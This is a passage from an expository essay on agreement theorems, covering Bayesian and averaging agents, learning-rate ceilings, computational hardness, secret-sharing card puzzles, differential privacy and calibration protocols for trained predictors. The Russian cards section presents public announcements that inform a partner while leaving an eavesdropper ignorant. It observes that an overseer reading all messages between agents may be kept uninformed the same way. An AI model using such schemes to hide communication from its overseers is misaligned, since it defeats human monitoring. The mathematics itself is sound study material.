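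α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + … + α_N W_N

where W₁ to W_N are the starting numbers and the αs, which add up to 1, depend only on the network and the weights. Google's PageRank scores web pages in the same way. If links run both ways and each agent gives equal weight to itself and each neighbour, an agent's α is proportional to the number of agents it averages over, itself included.

For Ann, Bob and Carol, the weights α are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Bob's is larger only because he sits in the middle. Their estimates start at 3/4, 1/4 and 3/4 and converge to about 0.54, while the pooled estimate is 0.75. If all three independent clues had pointed to yes, averaging would have kept everyone at 0.75, but the pooled estimate would have been 27/28, or about 0.96.

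The damage can be much worse in a lopsided network. In one example, 100 agents are linked only to a single hub, and everyone's clue is right 60% of the time, so each agent starts at 0.6 or 0.4. The hub's α is 101/301, about a third. If the event is true, the group typically settles near 0.55 when the hub's clue is right, but near 0.48, on the wrong side of a half, when it is wrong. The 101 agents are therefore right about 60% of the time, little better than the hub alone. Bayesian agents in the same network would pool all 101 clues and be right about 98% of the time. Among all networks of a given size, averaging works best when every α is equal.

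These agents reach agreement in either case, so an outsider cannot tell from the agreement alone how much of the group's evidence went into it.

### When agents reveal only what they choose

Many public announcements reveal only a choice, such as whether a firm enters a market or whether a trader buys or sells, and a choice is less informative than an estimate. Mossel and Tamuz give an example in which agents agree on a choice while most of their evidence goes unused. A hundred "senators" pool their clues, each of which is right two times in three, and announce which of two answers is more likely. No other agent has a clue strong enough to outweigh the announcement, so everyone follows it. Adding a million more agents would not make the group more likely to be right. Mossel and colleagues show that large groups who agree on a choice become nearly certain to be right if private evidence can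 be arbitrarily strong, because some agents would then hold clues that no senate could outweigh.

The problem persists even when agents keep receiving fresh evidence. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, studies agents who receive a new private signal in every period, see their neighbours' previous actions and then act. The true state stays fixed, and each possible state has exactly one correct action. An agent learns at rate r if its chance of choosing wrongly in period t shrinks roughly like e^(−rt). Brandl proved that at least one agent learns no faster than a ceiling that does not depend on the number of agents, the network or the agents' strategies. This ceiling is the average weight of evidence in one signal, for the pair of states that are hardest to tell apart and the agent best able to distinguish them.

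With two states and signals that are right with probability p, the ceiling is

(2p − 1) · ln( p / (1 − p) )

For p = 0.75 this ceiling is about 0.549. A lone agent learns at a rate of 0.144, and n agents who see each other's independent signals learn at n times that rate. Four agents who share their signals therefore learn faster than the slowest member of any group, however large, whose members see only each other's actions. At these long-run rates, the chance of error would fall a thousandfold in about 48 periods for a lone agent, about 13 for an agent at the ceiling, and less than one for a hundred agents who share their signals.

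The ceiling exists because each action has to be correct and also reveal the agent's private signals to its neighbours. To choose correctly almost all the time, an agent should go along with its neighbours when they all pick the same action, even if its own signals disagree. But then its action no longer reveals those signals. If every agent is that reluctant to go against its neighbours, there is some chance that they all settle permanently on the wrong action. Brandl's result covers strategies that a benevolent planner might assign, so the ceiling does not come from selfishness.

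A planner, though, can bring every agent's learning rate as close to the ceiling as we like, given enough agents, independent signals and a connected network. When all agents observe each other, the planner can do this by having each agent follow its own signals when they are decisive and otherwise copy the most popular action of the previous period. A planner can also make some agents learn faster at the expense of others. If half the agents act only on their latest signal, they never learn, but the other half learn at a rate that grows with the size of the group. This doesn't happen in equilibrium among rational agents who discount the future at a constant rate. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2024) showed that all such agents in a connected network learn at the same rate, so the ceiling applies to every one of them.

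Aaronson's two-bit messages are almost as coarse as an action, but they slow the agents only a little. Unlike saying "high", which commits the speaker to nothing, an action also has to be the right thing to do. Brandl points out that actions could reveal more if each state had two equally good ones, because an agent could use the choice between them to report its latest signal. With two possible signals, the agents would then learn as fast as if they saw every signal.

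### The cost of the calculation

The results so far assume that agents have unlimited time to think. In *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018) studied how hard the agents' reasoning is to compute. In their model, each agent receives one private clue, independent of the others' given the truth, and in every round all agents tell their neighbours which of two answers they think is more likely. In a connected network, everyone eventually gives the same answer or is indifferent between the two. The best upper bound they cite is N · 2^N rounds for N agents, or about 10,000 rounds for ten agents.

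The first replies are easy to work out because each agent's opening guess reveals its clue, and its neighbours only have to add up the weights. After that, the guesses an agent hears are no longer independent, because its neighbours may have listened to some of the same agents. Hązła and colleagues proved that working out an agent's next guess is then PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and any amount of time. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for such problems. The proof turns a logical formula into a network of agents in which one agent's correct probability is very close to 1 if the formula is true and very close to 0 if it is false. Even a rough approximation of that probability would settle the formula, so finding one is also PSPACE-hard.

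This is a worst-case result, for networks designed to be hard. Mossel and colleagues note that agents with independent, identically distributed clues can update efficiently when everyone hears everyone, as with a truly public announcement. The calculation is also fast in any network if the evidence follows a bell curve and agents announce their full beliefs. Inference from public forecasts may therefore be practical even when inference from gossip would take too much computation.

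Aaronson had already offered a more hopeful answer for two agents. He assumes only that each can evaluate the quantity in any given state and can draw random states from what either agent initially considers possible. Sampling gives approximate estimates, so when the true estimate lies at the border between two messages, a small error can change which one an agent sends. He therefore has both agents add a little noise to every announcement, which hides small errors, and they still (ε, δ)-agree within 2/(δε²) messages. To choose a message, Ann samples states she considers possible, then for each one samples states Bob would consider possible in it, and so on, with one level for each message. A referee who knew the true state and read the whole transcript could hardly tell the two agents from perfect Bayesians.

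The amount of work does not grow with the amount of private information, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 1/2, a very loose standard, the bound exceeds 2^36864 samples and evaluations. Aaronson expected later work to lower this bound considerably, and noted that real agents can probably take the conversation so far into account when they sample, which his agents cannot. The protocol shows that, in principle, computation need not prevent agreement. This does not contradict the hardness result, which concerns larger networks and allows no failures on unlikely inputs.

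### Many agents and many questions

Aaronson's agents share a prior and discuss one quantity. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, lets N agents start from different priors and asks them to agree on M questions. The agents may be people or AI systems, and the questions stand for the objectives that people want an AI system to pursue. Agents broadcast messages about each question, and the process ends when every pair is within ε on every question, with high probability. Nayebi's lower bound is that for some questions and priors, any protocol at all needs on the order of

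M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. Moving from ten agents and one question to a hundred agents and ten questions multiplies this by a thousand, while tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it.

With a common prior and a central hub, Aaronson's upper bound grows only in proportion to N for fixed ε and δ, and he notes that short messages would also work in that setting. So for large groups, the extra factor of N in N² must come from the differing priors or from counting a broadcast once for each recipient. The dependence on M is easier to accept, because agents learn nothing about one question by discussing an unrelated one.

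Nayebi also shows that agreement is possible without a common prior at the start. If each question has at most D possible states, perfectly rational agents need at most on the order of

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages. The first term pays for finding a prior they can all adopt, and the second for agreeing once they have it. The second term is probably too pessimistic. Nayebi quotes Aaronson's network bound with (δε)² in the denominator, where the original has δε², and putting the original through the same steps gives M² · N⁵ / (δε²). The first term is more worrying. D doubles with every yes-or-no fact that bears on a question, so the freedom from private knowledge that made Aaronson's result so striking is lost once the agents must build a common prior. For a restricted class of protocols, in which each bit can shift the odds only by a limited factor and the agents first construct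 a common prior by a standard method, Nayebi proves that a cost proportional to D is unavoidable.

Agents with limited computing power do even worse. Nayebi's sampling procedure takes time exponential in D. Part of this time is unavoidable with sampling, because if two agents' priors differ only about a very rare state, they must draw a huge number of samples before either is likely to encounter it. Under these theorems, then, agents who need to say little may still need to compute a great deal. This is a reason to require less of them than full Bayesian reasoning, as the calibration-based protocols for trained predictors do.

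## What agreement leaves hidden, and from whom

Two agents can agree from the start and learn nothing from each other. Suppose Ann and Bob each roll a fair die in private, and each announces the probability that the two rolls match. Whatever Ann rolled, Bob has a one in six chance of having rolled the same number, so she announces 1/6, and Bob does too for the same reason. Anyone could have predicted both announcements, so they don't rule out any pair of rolls, however many times Ann and Bob repeat them. If they showed each other the dice instead, the probability would become 0 or 1.

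A roll carries about 2.58 bits, and here the announcement leaks none of them, because it is the same for all six faces.

### Nearly fair dice

Now suppose both dice are slightly loaded. Everyone knows that the probabilities of rolling one to six on each die are 16.4%, 16.5%, 16.6%, 16.7%, 16.8% and 17.0%. If Ann rolls a six, she puts the chance of a match at 17.0% and says so. No other roll would have produced that figure, so Bob now knows what she rolled. He replies 1 if he also has a six and 0 if he doesn't, and she adopts his answer. They reach the pooled estimate after each has announced one informative figure.

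Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the loaded dice are the typical case. If the prior is picked at random from all possible priors, then with probability 1 two agents reach the pooled estimate after their first exchange of estimates. This is because two of Ann's cells will almost never give exactly the same posterior, so her estimate identifies her cell. The fair dice and the long runs of repeated estimates in the earlier examples depend on exact ties, which the slightest change to the prior would break.

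But agents can only use these tiny differences if they publish them. If Ann and Bob round to the nearest five points, every face of the loaded dice gives 15%, so they learn nothing from each other, just as with fair dice. Rounding to whole percentages (with halves going up) helps only a little. A one gives 16% and every other face gives 17%. Suppose neither of them rolled a one. Ann says 17%, so Bob learns that she didn't roll a one, and his estimate rises to somewhere between 19.7% and 20.3%, depending on his own roll. He says 20%. Ann infers that he didn't roll a one either, and also says 20%. Further announcements rule nothing out, so they continue to agree on 20%, although the pooled estimate is 0 or 1.

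Rounding matters more when agents have more private information. A whole percentage can take only 101 values, so an agent who knows the answers to twenty private yes-or-no questions can leak at most 6.7 of her 20 bits in one announcement. Exact ties are also more common in practice than a randomly drawn prior would suggest, because people deliberately make dice, shuffled cards and encryption keys uniform. So the theorem describes exact posteriors better than it describes the forecasts people publish.

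### Substitutes and complements

With the dice, each roll says almost nothing about a match until we know the other. To state this exactly, let W be the event, X Ann's evidence and Y Bob's. Ann's evidence on its own is worth I(X; W), its mutual information with the event. To someone who already has Bob's evidence, it is worth I(X; W | Y), which is the same quantity computed with Y known and averaged over the values Y can take. The two pieces of evidence are substitutes if

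I(X; W | Y) ≤ I(X; W)

and complements if the inequality goes the other way. Swapping X and Y gives the same verdict. In the table below, the clues concern an event with a prior of 1/2, and the values are in bits.

| Evidence | One piece alone | Added by the other piece |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two fair dice, event "they match" | 0 | 0.65 |
| Two slightly loaded dice, same event | 0.00002 | 0.65 |
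| Two independent clues, each right 3 times in 4 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One such clue that both agents saw | 0.19 | 0 |

Kong and Schoenebeck (2023), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, use narrower definitions that are easier to check. They call evidence substitutes if the agents' pieces are independent once we know the outcome, and complements if the pieces are independent before we know it. An identity connects these definitions to the inequality:

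I(X; W) − I(X; W | Y) = I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | W)

If X and Y are independent given the outcome, the last term is zero and the right-hand side cannot be negative, so the evidence satisfies the inequality for substitutes. If X and Y are unconditionally independent, I(X; Y) is zero and the right-hand side cannot be positive. Substitutes need not be independent given the outcome. If both agents saw the same clue, each copy is a perfect substitute for the other, but the two copies still match once we know the outcome.

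### When near-agreement pools the evidence

Kong and Schoenebeck call an agreement that fails to use the agents' combined evidence a false consensus. In their main example, two agents each privately see one coin flip and estimate the probability that the flips differ. Both immediately announce 1/2 and never change their estimates, although the two flips together would settle the question. When evidence is conditionally independent, exact agreement gives the pooled estimate, as discussed in the previous section. Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem extends this result to agents who only nearly agree, whatever kind of announcement they make.

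Let H be the public record so far, and let X₁ to Xₙ be the evidence of n agents. Suppose that, for someone who has read the record, each agent's evidence is worth at most ε further bits about the event. The theorem then bounds what the record has missed:

I(X₁, …, Xₙ; W) − I(H; W) = I(X₁, …, Xₙ; W | H) ≤ I(X₁; W | H) + … + I(Xₙ; W | H) ≤ nε

The equality holds because the record comes entirely from the agents' evidence, so everything that evidence shows about the event is either already in the record or still to come. The first inequality holds because the remaining pieces of evidence are substitutes, which together add no more information than the sum of what each adds alone. This requires the evidence to stay conditionally independent after the announcements, which it does because each announcement depends only on the speaker's own evidence and what is already public. If five agents each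 have at most 0.01 bits left to contribute, the group has missed at most 0.05 bits.

The same sum gives the wrong total for the fair dice. Each roll alone provides 0 bits, so the right-hand side would be 0, but the two rolls together provide 0.65 bits.

The proof also shows when rounding does harm. Suppose agents round away differences worth at most ε bits each. If their evidence is conditionally independent, they lose at most nε bits in total. If it is complementary, they may lose nearly everything. Ann and Bob, for example, round away differences worth 0.00002 bits and never find out whether their dice match.

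Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, reached a similar result independently, using squared error instead of bits. Let a and b be Ann's and Bob's estimates after some conversation, and let μ be the pooled estimate. If

¼ · average of (a − b)² ≤ ε

then, for evidence that meets their condition,

average of (μ − a)² ≤ 10 · ε^(1/3)

and the same holds for Bob.

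The condition is called rectangle substitutes. A rectangle is a pair of restrictions, one on what Ann may have seen and one on what Bob may have seen, and any record of a conversation amounts to such a pair. Within every rectangle, learning Ann's evidence must reduce the squared error of someone who already has Bob's evidence by no more than it reduces the squared error of someone who has neither.

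The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into N short intervals. Since Ann's and Bob's estimates are close, we can place the boundaries so that the two rarely fall in different intervals. Bob can therefore usually tell which interval Ann's estimate is in, and being told would hardly change his own estimate. An outsider who has been told the interval knows Ann's estimate to within 2/N, so the rest of her evidence would improve his forecast very little. Under the condition, it would improve Bob's even less. So learning everything Ann knows would barely change Bob's estimate, which must already be close to the pooled estimate. With shorter intervals, the outsider knows Ann's estimate more precisely, but Ann's and Bob's estimates are more likely to fall on different sides of a boundary. Choosing N to balance these two effects gives the cube root.

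The numerical guarantee is weak. If Ann's and Bob's estimates typically differ by one percentage point, the theorem allows a typical error of 54 points, which rules out almost nothing. A bound of 12 points would require them to agree to within a hundredth of a point. The result matters more for what it shows about the structure of the problem, such as that agents with such evidence who nearly agree stay fairly close from then on. In general, Aaronson found, two agents can nearly agree for many rounds and then suddenly disagree violently.

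Squared error is also a poor measure for rare events. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a one in ten billion chance and another gives it a one in a hundred chance, their forecasts are close by squared error. Frongillo and colleagues therefore prove versions of the theorem for a broad family of error measures. One of these is based on the logarithms of probabilities, and by that measure the two forecasts are far apart.

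The condition is demanding because it must hold in every rectangle. If the evidence falls short of it by δ on average, the bound on the squared error rises by δ. For the event that two coin flips differ, the shortfall is 1/4, which equals the squared error of estimating 1/2 when the pooled estimate is 0 or 1.

Ordinary evidence can fail the condition too. In an earlier example, Ann and Bob each saw a biased coin land heads, possibly on the same flip. They did not reach the pooled estimate because neither knew whether their evidence overlapped. A clue that both are known to have seen does no harm. The fact that Ann saw the first flip is not evidence about the coin's bias by itself, but combined with the fact that Bob saw the second, it shows that there were two heads rather than one. Each agent therefore holds a result, which behaves like a substitute, and a label for the flip, which behaves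 like one of the fair dice. Analysts who don't know which of their sources they share are in much the same position.

Even the pooled estimate does not reveal everything the agents know. Suppose Ann has two equally reliable clues, one pointing to yes and the other to no. Her estimate is 1/2 whichever clue points to yes, and knowing which one does would not help Bob answer the question. Agreement never reveals facts like this, which would not change the estimate, and they may be the ones an agent most wants to keep private.

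### What an outsider learns

Both theorems matter to anyone who wants to confer in public without being understood. Charlie, Aaronson's imaginary eavesdropper, has no evidence of his own, but he has the full public record, and Kong and Schoenebeck's bound applies to that record. If the agents' evidence is conditionally independent and they nearly agree, Charlie has all but nε bits of what they jointly know about the event.

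Charlie ends up with the same estimate as the agents on the published question, whatever kind of evidence they have. When the agents' estimates are common knowledge, their shared estimate is the probability given only what is common knowledge, which is also Charlie's estimate.

A partner can know more than Charlie before that point. When Ann announces a 17.0% chance that the loaded dice match, Bob and Charlie both learn that she rolled a six. Charlie's estimate stays at 17.0%, but Bob can see his own die, so he knows whether the dice match. If Bob acts on this knowledge without replying, Charlie may never find out. A partner can also know more than Charlie indefinitely about anything for which no one has published an estimate, even when every message is public.

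### The Russian cards puzzle

A puzzle from the 2000 Moscow Mathematical Olympiad gives an extreme example of this. *A case study in almost-perfect security for unconditionally secure communication* (2015) traces it to the nineteenth-century mathematician Thomas Kirkman. Anne and Bill each draw three cards from a deck of seven, numbered 0 to 6, and Cath gets the last one. Anne and Bill want to tell each other their hands without letting Cath learn who holds any card but her own. They can speak only in public and have not agreed on a code in advance.

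Suppose Anne holds 0, 1 and 2 (written 012), Bill holds 345 and Cath holds 6. Anne announces that her hand is one of these five:

012, 034, 056, 135, 246

Bill crosses out every hand that contains one of his own cards. That removes 034, 056, 135 and 246, so Anne must have 012 and Cath must have 6. He would have succeeded with any other hand too. Any two hands on the list share at most one card, so together they use at least five of the seven cards. That leaves at most two cards outside them, so at least one of Bill's three cards must be in one of the two hands, which lets him rule that hand out.

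Cath crosses out the hands that contain a 6. She is left with 012, 034 and 135 for Anne, which would give Bill 345, 125 or 024 respectively. Each of the cards 0 to 5 appears in at least one of Anne's three possible hands and is missing from at least one, so Cath cannot be certain who holds any of them. Bill then announces that Cath has the 6. Anne now knows the whole deal, and Cath has learned nothing. An outsider with no cards now knows exactly what Cath knows about the deal.

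Cath still learns a good deal. Before the announcement, Anne could have held any of 20 hands as far as Cath knew, and now only three are possible. If those three are equally likely, Cath has gained about 2.7 bits. Bill gained only 2 bits but learned Anne's exact hand, because his own cards had already narrowed the possibilities to four. The number of bits a listener gains is therefore a poor measure of whether a secret is safe.

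Cath can also make better guesses than before. As Atkinson, van Ditmarsch and Roehling (2007), in *Avoiding bias in cards cryptography*, point out, some cards appear in more of the remaining hands than others. Anne has card 0 in two of the three, so Cath can raise that probability from 1/2 to 2/3, while for card 2 it falls to 1/3. (In this deal the second guess would mislead her.) They avoid the bias with a list of seven hands:

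012, 034, 056, 135, 146, 236, 245

Every pair of cards appears together in exactly one of these hands. Cath crosses out the three hands with a 6 and is left with 012, 034, 135 and 245, in which each of the other cards appears exactly twice. So her probability that Anne holds any one of them stays at 1/2, while Bill can still work out the deal.

In *Combinatorial Solutions Providing Improved Security for the Generalized Russian Cards Problem*, Swanson and Stinson (2012) call an announcement scheme weakly secure if Cath can never be certain who holds a card, and perfectly secure if the announcement doesn't change her probabilities for single cards. They assume that she knows the rule Anne uses to pick her list, since a method that depends on hiding the rule is fragile. Their perfectly secure scheme for this deal has ten lists of seven hands. Each possible hand is on exactly two lists, and Anne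 picks one of the two at random. They also prove that when Anne's choices are balanced in this way, perfect security for this deal requires every pair of cards to appear exactly once in each list.

Even perfect security in this sense protects only information about single cards. In all four hands that Cath still considers possible for Anne, Anne holds exactly one of cards 0 and 5. Cath therefore knows that Anne has one of these cards and Bill has the other, but she doesn't know who has which.

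The reason for making an announcement can also give something away. Suppose Anne had added 235 to her original five hands. After crossing out the hands with a 6, Cath would have 012, 034, 135 and 235 left, and no card would be certain. But she can also consider whether Anne would have made that announcement with each of those hands. If Anne held 135 or 235, then for all she knew Bill might hold 046 and be unable to tell those two hands apart. If Cath assumes that Anne only makes announcements that are sure to inform Bill, she can cross out both. That leaves 012 and 034, so Anne must have card 0. Hans van Ditmarsch, whose *The Russian cards problem* (2003) gave the puzzle its name, calls the announcements in a proper solution safe communications.

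Whether the method works depends heavily on the deal. Swanson and Stinson show that no single announcement can inform Bill and keep Cath uncertain about every card unless Anne has at least two more cards than Cath. When the method does work, even unlimited computing power would not let Cath identify the deal, because several deals would still be possible given what she knows. An overseer who reads all the messages between a group of agents may be in the same position if the agents have private data that the overseer lacks.

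### Adding noise

Anne can keep Cath in the dark only because she knows how the cards were dealt. An agent who doesn't know what her listeners know can instead add random noise to what she publishes. Differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists introduced in 2006, defines how much protection this gives. Let M be a randomised rule for turning a set of records into an announcement. The rule has privacy cost c (usually written ε) if, for any two sets of records x and x′ that differ in one record, and for any collection S of possible announcements,

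P(M(x) is in S) ≤ e^c · P(M(x′) is in S)

So no announcement is much more likely with a given record than with a different one in its place. A listener trying to decide between the two records can change her odds by a factor of at most e^c. With c = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so a listener who starts at 50% can reach at most 52.5%.

This guarantee holds whatever the listener already knows, including all the other records, so it limits what a partner can learn as strictly as what an outsider can. Rounding gives no such guarantee. When Ann rounded her estimate for the loaded dice to a whole percentage, most rolls stayed well hidden, but "16%" revealed with certainty that the roll was a one.

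The cost adds up when an agent keeps publishing. If Ann makes ten announcements from the same records, each with fresh noise and a cost of 0.1, the factors multiply:

e^0.1 × e^0.1 × … × e^0.1 = e^(10 × 0.1) = e^1.0 ≈ 2.72

The total privacy loss is at most 1.0, so a listener's confidence could now rise from 50% to 73%. For example, if Ann publishes the same quantity ten times with fresh noise each time, listeners can average the figures to cancel much of the noise. Repeating one noisy figure ten times would limit the loss to 0.1, but listeners would learn nothing new from the repeats.

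How much accuracy does this take away? Suppose Ann publishes the share of her 1,000 customers who plan to buy again. Changing one customer's record changes the share by at most 0.001. A standard method adds noise whose average size is this largest possible change divided by c. For c = 0.1,

0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01

so her figure is off by one percentage point on average. If she wants ten announcements to cost only 0.1 in total, each may cost just 0.01, and the average error grows to ten points. With 10,000 customers it would be one point again.

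Ann can therefore protect one record among thousands and still make fairly informative announcements, but protecting everything she knows would make them much less informative. If her announcements have a total privacy loss of 1.0 for all her evidence, they cannot move a listener from 50% to more than 73% on any question, even if that evidence would justify 99%.

Suppose instead that Ann has a single yes-or-no clue that is right three times in four, and she wants to limit her privacy loss to 0.1. She can report the clue truthfully with probability 0.525 and reverse it otherwise. Her report is then right only 51.2% of the time, so it is nearly worthless on its own, but many such reports can be useful together. If 100 agents with independent clues do the same, the majority of their reports is right about 60% of the time. Without the noise, it would almost always be right. With 10,000 agents,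 the noisy majority is right more than 99% of the time, and listeners still know hardly anything about any one agent's clue.

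## When the agents are trained predictors

A trained model has no explicit prior that another agent could look up. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit past examples, and a reader of those predictions usually cannot reconstruct how the model produced them. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows that such agents can still reach agreement if their track records meet certain conditions.

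These conditions are forms of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases given a 70% forecast, about 70% turn out true, and likewise at every other level. We can check this from a list of forecasts and outcomes, without knowing how the forecaster reasons. But ordinary calibration is a weak condition. If 30% of a doctor's patients have an infection, she can say 30% for every patient and be perfectly calibrated.

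### One round between a doctor and a model

Suppose that each day a doctor and a model estimate the probability that a new patient has an infection. The model has the patient's records, and the doctor has examined the patient. The model announces 60%. The doctor takes this into account and replies 80%. The model then revises its estimate, and they keep taking turns until two successive estimates are within ε of each other. Both then learn whether the patient had the infection before moving on to the next day's patient.

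To check the doctor's record, we take all the days on which the conversation reached a given round and sort them by what the model had just announced and what she replied. On the days when the model said 60% and she replied 80%, about 80% of the patients must have had the infection. In general, for every pair of figures v′ and v,

share of true outcomes, when the other party said v′ and she replied v = v

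The model must meet the same condition on its own turns. Collina and colleagues call this condition conversation calibration. In practice, they sort the other party's figures into narrow ranges and allow small errors. A Bayesian with a correct prior always satisfies the condition, but an agent can satisfy it without being Bayesian. The condition only requires an agent's figures to be right on average given the other party's last figure, while a Bayesian's are right on average given the whole conversation.

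Ordinary calibration would not be enough to make the model and the doctor agree. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 90% chance of infection for half the patients and 10% for the rest, while the doctor always predicts 50%. Both are calibrated, but they never agree. The doctor fails the stricter test, because nine in ten of the patients to whom the model gives 90% have the infection. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) calls the general version of this test cross-calibration, which requires an agent's probabilities to stay correct after we take another agent's forecast into account.

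The bound on the number of rounds follows from a short calculation. On days when the model said v′ and the doctor replied v, a share v of the outcomes were true. The average squared errors are therefore

model: v(1 − v) + (v − v′)²

doctor: v(1 − v)

With 60% and 80%, these are 0.20 and 0.16. The doctor's reply lowers the squared error by exactly the square of the gap between the figures. From here the argument runs like Aaronson's, with a falling squared error in place of a rising average square, and it gives his bound of 1/(δε²) rounds without assuming a prior. Once small calibration errors are allowed for, Collina and colleagues prove that on all but a share δ of days the parties agree within

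K ≤ 2/(δε²)

rounds. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 4,000 rounds. Conversations that long would have to be very productive, because every extra round must make the forecasts more accurate.

The amount of practice the parties need is a bigger obstacle. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method that turns any existing model into a conversation-calibrated one, but it needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days. Ignoring constants, that is 8 billion days for the values above, and about 2 million even for ε = δ = 0.2. These figures cover the worst case, in which an adversary may choose the patients, and ordinary data may require far fewer days. The method also works only if outcomes become known, and it calibrates only the model, although the bound on rounds depends on the doctor being calibrated too.

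The protocol also works when the parties announce only the action they think best, such as a treatment. They agree when each considers the other's choice within ε of the best, which takes at most about 1/(δε) rounds, however many outcomes are possible. With n parties, 2n/(δε²) rounds are enough. It is enough for one party to be conversation-calibrated with each of the others, and each of them with that party.

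### Calibrated separately, miscalibrated together

Many systems skip the conversation and simply average the models' forecasts. The average can be miscalibrated even when every forecast in it is calibrated. Let an event have a prior of 1/2, and give Ann and Bob independent clues that are each right three times in four. Each announces 75% or 25%, and each is calibrated. When both say 75%, so does their average, but the event then happens with probability

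0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.9

When Ann and Bob both say 25%, the event happens only 10% of the time. Averaging their forecasts gives a number too close to 50% because it counts the second independent clue as a repeat of the first. Under conversation calibration, Bob would have to reply 90% if his own clue was a yes and he heard Ann say 75%.

Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, claims a much larger failure. In a simulation with five agents, correlated beliefs and a base rate of 30%, the group missed 20.3% of true cases, up from 2.8%, when each agent reported the figure that minimised its own expected squared error.

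There are good reasons to doubt this result. Wang assumes that each agent's belief is calibrated and that the event's true probability is the average of all the agents' beliefs. These assumptions generally conflict. If Ann believes 80% and expects Bob to believe 60%, then by the second assumption the probability given her evidence is 70%, so her 80% was not calibrated. The proof covers only two agents. Wang also reports an average bias of −0.375, which seems inconsistent with a base rate of 0.3 because the average forecast would have to be negative. In tests with five trained classifiers on real network traffic, the method Wang criticises missed 1.0% of attacks on one dataset, and the method Wang recommends missed 0.9%. The two-clue example is better evidence that calibrating each agent separately is not enough, and the error it shows is excessive caution.

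### Competing with a model that has all the data

Conversation calibration does not require the parties to use their evidence. If the doctor and the model both always predict 30%, they satisfy it and agree at once. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a requirement that makes the parties use their evidence.

Suppose Ann holds patients' scans and Bob holds the physicians' notes. They exchange predictions but never the scans or notes themselves. We compare their final predictions with those of a joint class of models, each of which takes both the scans and the notes as inputs. The class might contain all linear models whose coefficients stay within some limit. The goal is that over T days

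(1/T) · [ total squared error of their predictions − total squared error of the best joint model ]

shrinks to zero or below, where "best" means best in hindsight.

Ann has only scans, so she cannot train a joint model, but she can choose from a class of models that use scans alone. We sort the days by her current figure and Bob's last one, as before, and require that within each group no model in her class would have predicted better than the figure she gave. If the scans contain any usable signal, Ann can no longer meet this requirement by saying 30% every day. Bob must meet the same requirement with models that use only his notes.

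A further condition links the separate classes to the joint one by requiring that, for any distribution of cases, if some joint model predicts better than the best constant, then some model of Ann's alone or of Bob's alone does too. Collina and colleagues call this a weak learning condition because the improvement can be tiny. Suppose Ann and Bob have settled on the same figure each day, and consider the days when it was 40%. If a joint model could beat 40% on those days, then one of Ann's or Bob's own models could too. But Ann and Bob have each already met the requirement that none of their own models would do better, so no joint model can improve on their predictions.

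Linear models satisfy the condition. A joint linear model is a sum a + b, where a uses only scans and b only notes. If it beats the best constant, its covariance with the outcome y is positive, and

Cov(a + b, y) = Cov(a, y) + Cov(b, y)

so at least one term on the right is positive. The party with that term can improve on the constant by adding a small multiple of it.

The condition fails for the two coin flips in the previous section, where the event is that the flips differ. A joint model that compares the flips has zero error, but no model that uses only one flip can do better than the constant 1/2. The strength of the guarantee also depends on which joint class we choose. If we restrict it to linear models, the condition holds, but the guarantee is useless here because the best linear model of the two flips is also the constant 1/2.

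For linear models, the exchange can nevertheless succeed when the agents' evidence is far from substitutable. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) gives a simple example. Let x₁ and y be independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x₂ = y − x₁. Ann has x₁ and Bob has x₂. Because x₁ is independent of y, Ann announces 0. Bob announces his best prediction, x₂/2. Ann can now double his figure, add x₁ and get y exactly. This works even though their evidence is complementary, because Bob's announcement reveals x₂.

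A coordinator who collected only the agents' opening predictions would get 0 and x₂/2, and no way of combining these gives y. The agents therefore need to go back and forth, even though all the models are linear. Collina and colleagues also apply their result to Bayesians with a common prior. They show that, whatever the prior, Bayesians who reach agreement predict at least about as well as the best linear model of their joint evidence.

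### Agents that learn once and pass it on

In many pipelines of AI models, each agent acts only once. In the model Kearns and colleagues study, each agent trains once on its own features (inputs) and the predictions of the agents that feed into it, then passes on only its own prediction. If Ann comes before Bob in the example above, she passes on 0, leaving Bob with only x₂ and a squared error of 1/2. If Bob comes first, Ann predicts y perfectly. When a feature is useful only in combination with one that appears later in the sequence, its information is lost unless a later agent also has it.

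To state how the error falls along a chain, let D be the number of agents in it, and suppose that any M agents in a row have all the features between them. The excess error is the last agent's average squared error minus that of the best linear model of all the features. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is at most on the order of M/√D. Each agent can copy its predecessor, so the error never rises, and for linear learners

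error of predecessor − error of agent = average of (agent's prediction − predecessor's prediction)²

A long enough chain must contain a stretch of M agents over which the error barely falls. By this equation, these agents make nearly the same predictions. Each of them has made the best use of its own features, so this nearly shared prediction makes close to the best use of all the features.

Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) found the exact worst-case rate in *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation*. The excess error can stay above a fixed level until the chain's length, D, reaches M² agents, and then it falls in proportion to M²/D. If each agent sees one of ten features in rotation, M is 10. The guarantee may therefore not improve over the first 100 agents, and cutting the bound tenfold takes a chain of 1,000. The same rates hold for yes-or-no outcomes if agents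 pass on log-odds.

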